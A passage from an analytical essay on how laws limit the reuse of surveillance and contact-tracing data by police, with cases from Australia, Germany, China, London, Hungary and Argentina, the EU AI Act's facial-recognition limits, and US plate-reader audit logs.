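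So the government introduced such a law on June 15, 2021. Parliament passed it two days later, and most of it was in force by June 22. The act limits check-in data to contact tracing and closely related purposes, covers everything collected since December 5, and stops requests that were still pending. An individual who breaks it can go to prison for three years. Morris and Bunn argue that because the law passed so quickly, the state could have had these protections from the beginning.

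The act was written for check-in records, but police had other pandemic data. They ran the state's travel pass system and used personal information from it in more than a dozen criminal investigations, including some into drug offenses. Police elsewhere in Australia kept some access to check-in data. Queensland police told officers not to seek warrants for it "except in extraordinary circumstances", while a Victorian minister defended the right of police there to use it, according to The Mandarin's *Who's been looking at your check-in data?*.

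### COVIDSafe: the law arrived with the app

Australia's federal government had already restricted the use of contact-tracing data when it launched COVIDSafe, a voluntary Bluetooth app much like TraceTogether, on April 27, 2020. Two days before the launch, the health minister issued binding rules that confined the app's data to contact tracing, under an emergency power that overrides every other Australian law. Parliament replaced the rules with a statute that took effect on May 16. The statute made other uses of the data a crime, and investigators could use the data only to look into breaches of the app's own rules. One reason given in the statute for such strong protection was to encourage people to install the app.

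The statute gave the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, power to check state health departments as well as the federal one. It also required the federal health department to delete all COVIDSafe data once the app was no longer needed. The OAIC's *COVIDSafe Assessment 5 obligations after the end of the COVIDSafe data period* found that the department had stopped collecting data by August 16, 2022, and that it had deleted all the app's data from the national store. The one irregularity was that intelligence agencies had picked up some COVIDSafe data while collecting other material. Their watchdog found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it, according to InnovationAus' *OAIC reports just 11 COVIDSafe privacy complaints*.

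It is hard to tell how much the statute contributed to COVIDSafe's clean record. No police request for the app's data seems to have become public, and police who knew the law would have had little reason to make one.

### Mainz: a ban that two offices ignored

German restaurants had to keep lists of their guests during the pandemic, and many assured guests that the lists were only for tracing infections. Police took an interest in the lists anyway. In the law article *Die Verwendung von Corona-Gästelisten zur Strafverfolgung*, Niedernhuber (2020) notes that a new section 28a of the federal Infection Protection Act took effect on November 19, 2020. Its fourth subsection bars police from using the lists.

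A year later, on November 29, 2021, a man suffered severe head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz, Germany, and died a few days afterward. The restaurant used Luca, a private app that logged guests' visits. Police and prosecutors asked the city's health office for the log, and the office obtained the details of 21 guests from the app's operator and passed them on. Murphy (2022), in *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*, cites reports that the health office got the data by simulating an infection at the restaurant, as the police had asked it to.

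The agencies involved later admitted that this was unlawful. The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings and called it worrying that prosecutors and the health office had acted this way even though the law had changed some time before, according to *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der Luca-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reports that politicians warned the affair would help protest groups opposed to all pandemic restrictions.

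A paper from the state parliament, the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, lists other investigations in the state involving guests' contact data, including one into suspected gang theft. In December 2021, police in Mainz used the contact slip a man had filled in at a bar to identify him after he made sexual insults to a waitress. The file does not record whether she offered the slip or an officer asked for it.

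Bavaria is the closest Germany has come to a success. Police there had written instructions that the ban applied to them. In July 2021 a bar owner who had been hurt in an attempted killing gave officers a page of the guest list that he thought contained an attacker's name. According to the Bayerischer Landtag, the state's parliament, the police had not asked for the page and did not use it. The police themselves supplied this account and gave no reason, but the crime was serious and the page probably named an attacker, so the ban is the obvious explanation.

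### Zhengzhou: the people in charge of the codes

In China, the health code on a person's phone decided whether they could enter a shop or board a train. A red code was for people who were infected or had been in close contact with an infected person. In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals. Depositors began traveling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest, and in June their codes turned red.

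The city's anti-corruption authority counted 1,317 depositors with false red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a code at a venue in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone had sent them, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*. Whoever changed the codes was evidently working from a list of the banks' customers, not exposure records. Two leaders of the city's epidemic control headquarters gave the order. An official responsible for "stability maintenance", the Chinese term for preventing unrest, carried it out with a colleague from the health code office and a manager at a local data company.

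Cao (2022) reports in *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud* that investigators relied on Henan's regulations on the use of health codes. The city punished all five people within about a week of announcing its inquiry. Two days later, a national health official said the codes were for epidemic control only, according to Zhang (2022) in *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only*.

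In July depositors' codes turned red again, and Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* could not establish why. The cause may have been a fault or an old database entry, or somebody may have deliberately changed the codes again, a few weeks after five people were demoted or discredited over the first incident.

### Whether a murder should be an exception

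Few people defend what happened in Zhengzhou, but murder cases are harder to judge. Singapore's government made the fullest argument for reuse, saying it would be unreasonable to put one class of data out of reach when lives are at stake. Balakrishnan pointed out that police can get bank and phone records, which are also private. Tan asked members of Parliament to imagine police trying to prevent a second terrorist attack while the government held a record of whom the attackers had met.

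The real cases are less dramatic but more persuasive. The racetrack where Martin died had a crowd of potential witnesses, and the police probably feared revenge attacks between gangs. In Mainz, 21 diners might have seen how a man came by a fatal injury. If nobody contacts such witnesses, the person responsible may go free, or an innocent companion may stay under suspicion. The man cleared by San Diego's streetlight video might also have remained a suspect without it. Supporters of a ban without exceptions should admit that it can lead to these outcomes.

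The reply is that banks need records to operate, whereas contact records existed only because governments asked or ordered people to create them, with a promise to limit how they would be used. Police who cannot use them are no worse off than they were in 2019. That is little comfort to a victim's family, since the list now exists, but it weakens the comparison with bank records.

Public health officials add that if people expect the police to read their check-ins, some will stop checking in, and the resulting infections will also have victims, although no one will be able to identify them. The Conversation's *Police debacle leaves the McGowan government battling to rebuild public trust* holds governments responsible because police can be expected to pursue any evidence they may legally have. It argues that the law has to be in place before the app is released.

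An exception for murder might not stay limited to murder. Western Australian police asked for check-in data over a cut lip. In Singapore, several members of Parliament wanted to add molestation and offenses against vulnerable people to the seven categories. Tan agreed that the data would help solve those crimes but said they were less serious than the others. The list stayed at seven, at least on paper, and it is a reasonable compromise for a government that is candid about it from the start. The data protection commissioner for Rhineland-Palatinate, Dieter Kugelmann, had proposed another compromise in *Polizei sollte auf Corona-Gästelisten nur mit richterlichem Beschluss zugreifen*, under which police could see a guest list only with a judge's order, and never for a parking offense or minor damage.

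### Whether people stopped using the apps

The available figures do not support the fear that police access would drive people away from contact tracing. TraceTogether covered 78% of Singapore's residents when the government disclosed police access in January 2021, and about 92% of people over the age of six by the end of April. In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, according to Mothership (2021). *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reports that the total had reached 1,155 out of 4.9 million users by April 30.

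SafeWA use also appears to have held steady after the government announced its bill on June 15, 2021. People had scanned in more than 245 million times by that day, according to WA Government's *New Bill to further protect information obtained for COVID-19 contact tracing* (2021), and more than 463 million times by late November, according to Health Support Services' *SafeWA turns one* (2021). That works out at about 1.3 million scans a day both before and after the announcement.

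But people could not easily opt out in either place. *Singapore admits police can access contact tracing data*, an AFP report in the Manila Bulletin, attributes the rise in TraceTogether use to privacy assurances and to Singapore's decision to make it compulsory for entering some public places, such as malls. Before then, privacy worries had kept take-up low. Western Australia's rule was also compulsory, although police had not fined anyone under it by mid-2021 and visitors could sign a paper register instead. Western Australia's parliament also banned police use within days of the disclosure, so the later scans do not show how people would have behaved if police had kept their access.

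None of these cases involves a voluntary app whose data police were known to be using, which would be a better test. The figures do rule out large numbers of people quitting where participation is compulsory. They cannot show how many people left their phones at home, gave a false name, or will be slower to cooperate next time.

### Where the rules made a difference

Singapore and Western Australia, the two governments that relied on a promise alone, found that a general police power overrode it. Moscow's quarantine checks had needed no new law either. From the first day, COVIDSafe's rules had a provision that put their limit above other laws, and Singapore and Western Australia later added one too.

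Western Australia comes closest to a controlled comparison. In December 2020 its health department held data under two sets of rules. Federal criminal law protected any COVIDSafe data it held, and the department's head had signed an agreement on handling that data in August, three months before SafeWA launched. The department's own check-in records had no such protection, and police obtained them. A comparable state law later ended the practice, which police had refused to give up voluntarily. No other case here has such clear evidence of demand for the data, though the evidence shows that a practice ended, not that a particular request was refused.

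The comparison is still imperfect because the apps collected different data. SafeWA placed people at an address at a particular time, which is what detectives usually need. COVIDSafe and TraceTogether recorded only which phones had been near each other, and the single known police request for such data produced nothing, so police might have left those two apps alone under any law.

In Mainz and Zhengzhou, clear rules failed because the people who held the data helped break them. The Mainz health office could have refused, and Singapore's law states that anyone who receives an unlawful order may refuse it. In Zhengzhou, the officials who ran the codes misused them, so nobody outside the epidemic control apparatus had to agree. The punishments came after the depositors had missed their protest.

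Five places with different police forces and courts are too few to isolate the effect of a statute. They also include only cases that became public, some of them by luck. In March 2021, three months before the public heard of the police orders, Western Australia's health department told the state's auditor general about them because the auditor had picked SafeWA for a routine check of government software.

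## Rules that limit data to a stated purpose

Singapore and Western Australia had to pass special laws to tie their pandemic data to contact tracing. The European Union has a general rule, called purpose limitation, that ties personal data to the purpose it was collected for, whether a city gathers it with a camera, a sensor or a parking app. When police or a ministry want the data for something else, the rule restrains them less than its wording suggests, mainly because other laws can override it. Narrower, blunter versions of the rule have held up better.

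### The compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from processing it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Public archiving, research and statistics count as compatible. A new use can differ from the original purpose and still be lawful.

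Under Article 6(4), the organization must weigh several factors, none of them decisive: how closely the original and new purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data and its relationship with the people concerned, how sensitive the data is, what the new use could do to those people, and whether safeguards such as encryption protect them.

The GDPR does not apply in San Diego, but the city's streetlights show how its compatibility test works. If the city had named traffic studies as its only purpose, the link between that purpose and solving a homicide would be weak. People walking under a streetlight have no dealings with the traffic planners and would not expect them to keep video for detectives. The footage shows faces and movements, and its use may lead to an arrest or, as in the Gaslamp Quarter case, a dropped charge. In the city's favor, it kept the video only briefly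 and restricted access to it. A careful data protection officer would probably still have called the police use incompatible with traffic studies.

But San Diego's ordinance also named public safety, so a detective's request falls within the purpose for which the city collected the data, and the compatibility test never applies. In a 2013 opinion on the directive that the GDPR replaced, the EU's data protection authorities said that vague purposes such as "future research" would usually not be specific enough. "Public safety" looks open to the same criticism, and in *Glukhin* the European Court of Human Rights objected to similar breadth in Russia's "administration of justice" exemption. However, someone has to bring a complaint, and the cameras are usually installed by then.

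Even a precisely stated purpose may not prevent reuse. The factors in Article 6(4) apply only when the new use rests on neither consent nor a law. They do not apply if a national law allows the reuse and is a necessary and proportionate way of protecting public security or prosecuting crime. Detectives can generally rely on such a law. The compatibility test is therefore least useful against the police and most useful against reuses that no statute provides for, such as a parking office that wants to sell its records to an insurer.

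### Police data and the German court's question

Once the police hold the data, a separate EU directive for law enforcement applies, adopted in 2016 alongside the GDPR. Like the GDPR, it requires data to be collected for specified purposes, but its Article 4(2) lets police reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if a law authorizes this and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. The directive doesn't list factors to weigh, such as context or people's expectations. If national law allows it, police can use footage that a city handed over for a murder inquiry to investigate vandalism.

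In its 1983 census judgment, Germany's constitutional court derived from the constitution a right to decide how one's own data is disclosed and used, and it required legislators to define precisely the purpose of compulsory data collection. On April 20, 2016, in a ruling on the counterterrorism powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office, it explained how this limits reuse. The authority that collected the data generally needs no new justification to keep using it for the same task and to protect the same interests. Any other reuse is a change of purpose, and the court then asks whether the constitution would allow the police to collect the data again for the new use by comparably intrusive means.

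Suppose police bug an apartment to prevent a bombing and overhear a resident describing a burglary. They could not lawfully bug an apartment to solve a burglary, so the burglary detectives cannot have the recording. The court relaxed the test in one respect. The police do not usually need the degree of suspicion or danger that a new surveillance operation would require, as long as the data contains a concrete lead. (It made an exception for bugged homes and hacked computers, where the original danger threshold applies again.)

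Asking whether police could have collected the data afresh is a much better test than asking whether two purposes are compatible, because it has a fairly definite answer and does not depend on how somebody worded the original purpose. But it protects data in proportion to how intrusive the collection was, and a city camera is not very intrusive compared with a hidden microphone. Police can often get street video for ordinary offenses, so the test will allow them to reuse much of it.

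On February 16, 2023, the court ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police run automated analysis across their own databases. Hesse's police were doing so thousands of times a year with software from Palantir. The court held that such analysis can intrude on privacy in its own right, because combining many records can reveal things about a person that no single record contained. A lawful purpose for each record therefore does not justify analyzing all of them together.

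Both laws allowed almost any data and method. For powers that broad, the court required a sufficiently concrete danger to something particularly important, such as a person's life or liberty. Legislators can require less danger if they restrict the data and the methods. This partly closes the gap that Naarttijärvi identified for software that becomes more capable. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own. Hesse rewrote its provision, and its police kept the software.

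Such rulings take time to put into practice. Seven years after the 2016 judgment, the Bundesministerium des Innern und für Heimat's *Gesetzesentwurf zur Neustrukturierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes und Änderung anderer Gesetze* (2023), a draft law from the federal interior ministry, acknowledges that provisions in the federal police statute still needed adapting to that judgment. Most of the statute dated from 1994.

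### London's charging cameras

London began charging drivers to enter the city center in February 2003, and Transport for London used cameras that read license plates to check who had paid. British law at the time implemented the older EU directive, which had much the same purpose rule as the GDPR. Police could ask for records one investigation at a time.

In July 2007, weeks after two car bombs failed to explode in central London, the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, signed a certificate that exempted Transport for London and the Metropolitan Police from parts of the Data Protection Act on national security grounds, as the act allowed. Counterterrorism officers could then see number-plate data from Transport for London's cameras in bulk and in real time. The Home Office said they could not use the data against ordinary crime, and the police had to report on the arrangement to the Information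 Commissioner each year.

The cameras' stated purpose was still to collect a charge, but the exemption meant that this purpose no longer restricted the police. Parliament did not vote on the change. A tighter statement of purpose in 2003 would have made no difference. The GDPR has the same gap because it does not apply to national security, which remains each member state's own responsibility.

Police could use the cameras only for national security, but in 2014 the mayor, Boris Johnson, consulted Londoners on letting them use the cameras against other crime. In 2022 campaigners began a legal challenge after his successor, Sadiq Khan, gave the police access to the larger camera network that enforces the city's emissions charge.

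### A toll law that shuts out other laws

Germany charges trucks by distance on its main roads, and the toll system holds data that would be useful to criminal investigators. *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a legal opinion by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists the system's data as the route, the place and time of payment, the license plate and, from roadside checks, the driver's name and a picture of the vehicle. According to the opinion, this is enough to reconstruct a truck's movements.

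The German government's first truck toll bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung von streckenbezogenen Gebühren* (2001), had an ordinary purpose clause, which allowed data from collecting and checking the toll to be used "exclusively for these purposes". But on August 21, 2003, more than a year before any truck paid the toll, a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of toll data to help find a stolen container truck with a toll device on board. The judge read the clause narrowly, in light of provisions in the Code of Criminal Procedure that let investigators obtain telecommunications records.

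After the federal data protection commissioner wrote to parliament suggesting a clarification, legislators added a sentence in 2004 that bars any "transmission, use or seizure of these data under other legal provisions" (in translation). They added it twice, once for the billing data and once for the data from roadside checks.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste explain why this works. Germany's general data protection act at the time also tied data to its purpose, but its exceptions included the prosecution of crimes and administrative offenses. Police could have used that exception, or the seizure and surveillance powers in the Code of Criminal Procedure, to get the toll data. The added sentence rules out both options because each of those laws is an "other legal provision". Two ordinary rules of interpretation support the same result, since a specific law prevails over a general one and a later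 law over an earlier one. And because parliament had explicitly considered criminal investigations, a judge could no longer suppose that it had overlooked them.

The original clause stated for officials what the data was for. The new sentence also addressed the person most likely to request the data and named the tool that person would use to get it. Australia's COVIDSafe rules did the same.

A harder case arose within a year, when the ban kept prosecutors from using toll data to investigate a truck driver who had used his vehicle to kill someone. This meets the strict test for a safeguard that has prevented repurposing, because investigators had a use for the data, the system could have supplied it, and the parliament's lawyers recorded that the statute barred its use. The lawyers took the facts from a press report, so the details of the case are less certain than the legal position.

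The opinion argues that the ban might be constitutionally doubtful if toll data were the only possible way to solve a capital crime, because the state has a duty to prosecute, but it found no sign that this was so here. It adds that a court cannot interpret a statute against its clear wording and parliament's evident intent, so even a sympathetic judge would have struggled to find an exception. It suggests that parliament consider bringing the toll law into line with the general act, which would have restored the exception for prosecuting crime.

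An interior minister told the news agency dpa that his ministry was drafting a bill to lift the toll system's purpose limit, according to the Humanistische Union's statement *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*. The Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties association, replied that parliament had authorized the system only on condition that the limit applied. The argument that the government should keep to that condition is probably the limit's strongest political protection.

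The Humanistische Union's *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden* discusses the murder of a victim it calls Anna, in which investigators knew only that the killer might be a truck driver. Searching the toll records would have meant going through the movements of hundreds or thousands of uninvolved drivers. This is a fair objection to such a search, but it is much weaker where the police already have a suspect and a plate number, as in the case of the driver who used his truck as a weapon. Supporters of the ban have to accept that it has a drawback in such cases.

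The demand did not go away. When the government drafted a toll for passenger cars in 2014, with a similar ban on other uses, the Federal Criminal Police Office asked for access almost as soon as the bill became known. (The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the car toll in 2019, before it had started.)

The ban on reusing truck data is still in force. A federal trunk road toll act replaced the original law in 2011, and Toll Collect, the company that runs the system, says on its *Data protection* page that the act strictly prohibits passing the data to third parties. The most recent amendment, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), took effect on December 1, 2025, and did not change the ban.

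The permitted purpose is still the toll, but the amount of data it covers has grown, so a strict purpose limit evidently does not keep a database small. The 2025 amendment lets inspectors read more from the devices in trucks, including, for some types, every change in the device's operating state over the previous ten hours, with time and place. After a check, they can follow certain data from the truck until the end of its trip, for up to 90 minutes. The company says on its page that all data is for billing alone, which is slightly too simple. A 2021 bill in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, aimed to clarify that officials could also use toll data for statistics and as evidence in proceedings to recover unpaid tolls or impose fines.

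The clause would be hard to copy for a city's cameras. A toll has one clear purpose, and because the state forces drivers to hand over the data, they have a strong claim to a guarantee in return. Most city cameras, however, are there partly for the police. The clause could work for sensors with a single civilian function, such as traffic counters or emissions cameras, if the legislature adopts it before the police come to depend on the data. A city council could not do this alone, because a local rule does not override a national code of criminal procedure.

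### Hungary rewrites the limits

The German ban lasts as long as parliament wants it to. In Hungary, the ruling majority removed a limit in a single day.

Hungary has a national register for face matching, based on a 2015 law. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, an analysis by a network of European digital rights groups, describes how it works. A state forensic institute receives photos from identity card, passport and driver's license records, and from criminal and asylum files. It converts each photo into a template, deletes the picture and keeps a code linking the template to the original record. When investigators send in an image through the standard procedure, two experts must independently agree on any match.

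The procedure for infractions, which are petty offenses below the level of crime, is quicker and involves a lighter check. Police connect directly to the system, which returns codes for the five closest matching faces, and officers decide which of them might be the suspect.

Until 2025, Hungarian police could use face matching only for infractions that carried a possible jail term. On March 18, 2025, parliament extended it to all infractions. The same package banned assemblies that breach the prohibition on depicting or promoting homosexuality in Hungary's child protection law, which in practice meant Budapest Pride, the annual LGBTQ march. Attending a banned assembly became an infraction punishable by a fine of up to €500, according to *Hungary*, an overview of 2025 in the legal journal eucrim. Parliament passed the package within 24 hours, without public debate, and it took effect on April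 15.

The justification was a constitutional amendment that gave children's rights priority over every other right except the right to life. In a briefing on the amendment, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, called the facial recognition rule a disproportionate restriction of data protection because it applied regardless of how serious an offense was.

The changes did not break purpose limitation in any obvious way. People had supplied their photos to get a passport or a license, but a statute had authorized the matching for years, and a new statute widened it. EU law allows this if the national law is necessary and proportionate. A lawyer challenging the change has to argue about proportionality in court, which usually takes several years, while the new power takes effect within weeks.

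Seventeen EU countries backed a statement on Hungary's law, and the European Commission began examining the country's facial recognition plan, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Hungary's minister for EU affairs, János Bóka, replied, "There is no such thing in Hungary as a Pride ban."

The marches went ahead anyway. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, from ECNL, a European organization that defends civil society groups, reports a record turnout of 200,000 to 300,000 people in Budapest. It also reports that people saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 Pride events in Budapest and Pécs. The sightings are evidence that the police brought the equipment, but not that they used it to identify or fine anyone. If the law was meant to keep people at home, it failed that year, at least in Budapest. In a submission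 to the United Nations that November, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee said the authorities had banned events they considered LGBTQ-related and could collect the fines like taxes, without an effective remedy.

Before any court changed the situation, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán lost the election of April 12, 2026 to Péter Magyar, whose party won more than two-thirds of the seats. Nine days later the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law behind the assembly ban violated EU law, including the GDPR and the Union's founding values, according to *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026), a later overview in the same journal. The ruling came almost five years after the law passed and concerned restrictions on what minors could see, not face matching. In June prosecutors dropped charges they had filed in February against the organizers of the Budapest and Pécs marches.

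The new government at first left the 2025 rules in place. In June 2026 the police accepted the notification for Budapest Pride, but provisions that could be used to harass marchers were still in force, and civil society groups asked the government and parliament to repeal them, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026).

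On October 13, 2026, Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the passages on promoting and depicting homosexuality from the child protection law. It replaced them with a general ban on content that could "seriously impair" a child's development (Ellerton, 2026, *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*). AFP called it the first significant step toward lifting the restrictions on LGBTQ people since Magyar took office, according to Meduza's *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions* (2026).

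Removing the passages from the child protection law takes away the prohibition on which the assembly ban rested. But it does not repeal the rule that opened face matching to every infraction, which is in a separate statute, the Infractions Act. Unless parliament amends that act too, Hungarian police can still run a jaywalker's face against the nation's passport photos. The politicians who wanted this power to deter one march wrote it to cover all petty offenses, so it can outlast both the ban and the government that introduced it.

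### The AI Act's limit on live recognition

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains an unusual purpose limit that national parliaments cannot change on their own. It restricts what police may use the software for, regardless of the cameras' original purpose.

Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using live facial recognition, and other "real-time" remote identification by body or behavior, in places open to the public, except where strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to look for missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find suspects in crimes on a fixed list, including murder, rape, terrorism, drug trafficking and armed robbery, provided the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four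 years.

If the rule applied in Moscow, it would distinguish between uses that ran on the same equipment. A watchlist of murder suspects could be lawful, but a list of draft evaders, car thieves or people who had once attended a rally would not be. Adding a second list would still be easy, but police would need one of the Act's three purposes for each person on it.

A court or an independent authority must also authorize each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without authorization if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if refused. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. The ban is total in any member state that has not passed its own law allowing police to use the exceptions.

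The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the Act's penalties since August 2025, although each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies. Hungary's law was the first serious test of the ban, and it shows where the ban's wording is open to dispute.

EDRi argues that Hungarian police identification can count as real-time under the Act even though it uses still images, which the government could cite as a defence. It says the Act also covers identification after short delays, to prevent circumvention, and that the Commission's guidelines treat a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the place. The system is therefore real-time in effect if officers at a march can send a frame from their own video directly to the register and get five names while the marcher is still there. This argument is persuasive, but it assumes that police work this way during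 demonstrations. EDRi inferred the practice from the legislation and filed a freedom of information request to confirm it.

The other dispute is over what counts as law enforcement. The Act's definition refers to criminal offenses, and Hungary classes attending a banned march as an infraction. EDRi points out that EU judges consider the nature of an offense and its penalty as well as its national label, and that organizing a banned assembly was a crime in Hungary anyway, with up to a year in prison. That is still far below the four years the exception requires. EDRi adds that excluding infractions would be absurd, since people suspected of trivial offenses would have less protection than people suspected of serious ones. This argument is hard to dispute, but no court has ruled on the point, and ECNL noted a year after the law passed that Hungary's use of facial recognition remained unchallenged.

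Some city uses fall outside the ban. The Act does not cover systems used solely for national security, which was London's justification for opening its charging cameras. A health or transport department that runs live recognition for its own purposes is subject mainly to the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data.

The largest gap is searches of recorded video, which the Act classes as high-risk rather than banned. Police must link each search to a specific offense and, when looking for a particular suspect or convict, get approval from a court or administrative authority within 48 hours. They do not need that approval for the first identification of a suspect from facts directly tied to the offense. The offense need not be on the list of serious crimes. These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December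 2027. The proposal did not change the ban on live use, but that ban would not have covered the searches of recordings that followed Moscow's April 2021 rally.

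## Audit logs: what they record and who reads them

To enforce a rule about why police may search a system, someone has to know what each search was for, and police agencies mostly rely on audit logs for that. A log can prevent misuse only if the system records the search, somebody reads the entry and understands that something is wrong, and somebody with authority acts on it before the next search. In Moscow the first step fails, because Russian law does not require police to record their use of facial recognition. Argentine and American authorities had records, and the failures there came at later steps.

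### What an entry holds

When an officer searches Flock's plate readers, the software records the officer's name, the agency and the time, according to Suncoast Searchlight, a Florida news outlet. The officer enters the plate number or a description of the vehicle, a reason and sometimes a case number. The entry goes into the logs of the officer's agency and every network the search reached. A police department can therefore see its own officers' searches and outsiders' searches of its cameras.

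The fields that the software fills in are hard to fake unless the officer uses someone else's login. Prosecutors in Indianapolis charged an officer who allegedly used someone else's login to look up his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, a running list kept by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers. In Savannah, Georgia, an officer's husband, a federal immigration agent, ran close to a thousand searches through her account, according to *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), published by DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras. The Institute for Justice's list includes no mention of an officer deleting an entry.

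Officers had little need to delete anything from the logs, because they write the reasons for their searches themselves. The Wisconsin Examiner found that the sheriff's office in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, gave "f" as its reason 806 times. Activists in Joplin, Missouri, obtained their police department's log and counted one-word reasons such as "suspicious" or "drugs" in 85% of searches, and a link to a criminal case in less than 3%. After Flock began filtering out forbidden search terms in some states, officers discovered that the software would accept "hehehe", according to Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. Flock later replaced the text box with a menu, but Marlow points out that officers can pick an acceptable purpose from it whether or not it is true.

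A vague reason does not prove misuse. Waukesha's sheriff's department told the Examiner that its policy requires officers to document their use of Flock in their reports, so some of those 806 entries may have a proper case file behind them. Plausible reasons are harder for a reviewer to question. The Examiner reports that a Milwaukee officer accused of tracking two people 179 times had typed "investigation", the most common reason Wisconsin police gave in the first half of 2025. Another Wisconsin officer allegedly labeled searches for his girlfriend as "welfare" checks.

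### Buenos Aires

In 2019 Buenos Aires introduced live facial recognition on about 300 cameras, including some in railway stations and the subway, to find people on a national fugitive list of about 40,000 names. The city could also request people's data from the national identity registry, and each request left a record.

Judge Roberto Gallardo, who examined those records in a lawsuit over the system, found that the city had requested personal data almost 10 million times. It had requested Vice President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner's data 226 times and President Alberto Fernández's 76 times, according to an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city had also looked up journalists, human rights activists and politicians from several parties, according to Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition*.

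Ten million requests for 40,000 fugitives is an average of 250 per fugitive, and repeated lookups of the same people could account for part of the total. The city's justice and security ministry said its registry searches also served other procedures that the courts had authorized, which could account for many of the requests too. But Gallardo said the government never explained why it wanted so much data on people who were not fugitives. He demanded a full trace of the transfers, focusing on 62 cases that included the president and vice president, according to Biometric Update's *Argentine judge demands answers on how police got irregular biometrics access*. The requests alone do not show that the cameras ever looked for these people.

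The records existed from the beginning, but they became an issue only in 2022, three years after the system started, because people had gone to court. Logs would have helped little with the system's other known fault, errors in the fugitive database, which had led to 140 police checks or arrests by March 2020. Guillermo Ibarrola spent a week in prison because he had the same name as a suspect. The log entry for such a search looks correct because the mistake is in the database.

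Judge Gallardo ordered Buenos Aires to suspend its facial recognition system in April 2022, in a case that began when a woman who should not have been on the list was detained, according to La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema*. That September, a city court ruled that the conditions under which the system operated were unconstitutional, Chatham House reports. By late October, Gallardo was no longer handling the case. The system was still suspended at the end of 2025, although several provinces were adopting similar ones, according to Brodersen (2025), in *Reconocimiento facial*. In Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*, the Argentine digital rights advocate Beatriz Busaniche described the difficulty with restarting it: "The big problem is who does the audit and how."

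### Who reads the American logs

In the United States, outsiders have done much of the reading of audit logs. Suncoast Searchlight used a log released by Danville, Illinois, to study police in Florida. Its reporters searched the reasons listed in the log for words such as "immigration" and "ice", excluding words like "police" that contain "ice". They found that the Florida Highway Patrol used such terms far more than other agencies in the state, especially during an immigration crackdown in April 2025. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's data. The city shut its cameras down and covered them, according to the Institute for Justice (2026).

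The size of the logs discourages people from reviewing them. A rural sheriff's office in North Carolina released five months of entries showing 6,389,309 searches of its cameras by 4,129 agencies, or about 42,000 searches a day. At ten seconds per entry, a single day's log would take about 117 hours to read. Computers can count the entries, but misspellings make the text harder to search. Journalists at Range Media, who analyzed 2.3 million searches of cameras in Spokane County, Washington, had to look for "drigs" and "drygs" as well as "drugs".

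A department's own officers generate far fewer entries, but supervisors may not read those either. Thirteen states require police to audit their use of plate readers, according to the Policing Project at New York University. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that some experts suspect many logs go unread. The Institute for Justice (2026) says that Norfolk, Virginia, one of the cities it is suing, has too few auditors to review the records effectively.

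Someone who spots misuse in an audit log may not be able to stop it. In July 2025 a lieutenant in Jerome County, Idaho, noticed hundreds of plate-reader searches by the sheriff, George Oppedyk, labeled "test", and told the chief deputy, according to East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife’s vehicle*. But both men worked for Oppedyk. After a prosecutor complained to the state attorney general, Oppedyk kept searching for his wife's car several times a day for weeks. He said he was checking the system's reliability. The attorney general could not prove a crime and noted that Idaho has no specific offense of misusing plate readers. Oppedyk left office more than two years early.

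### The Illinois audit

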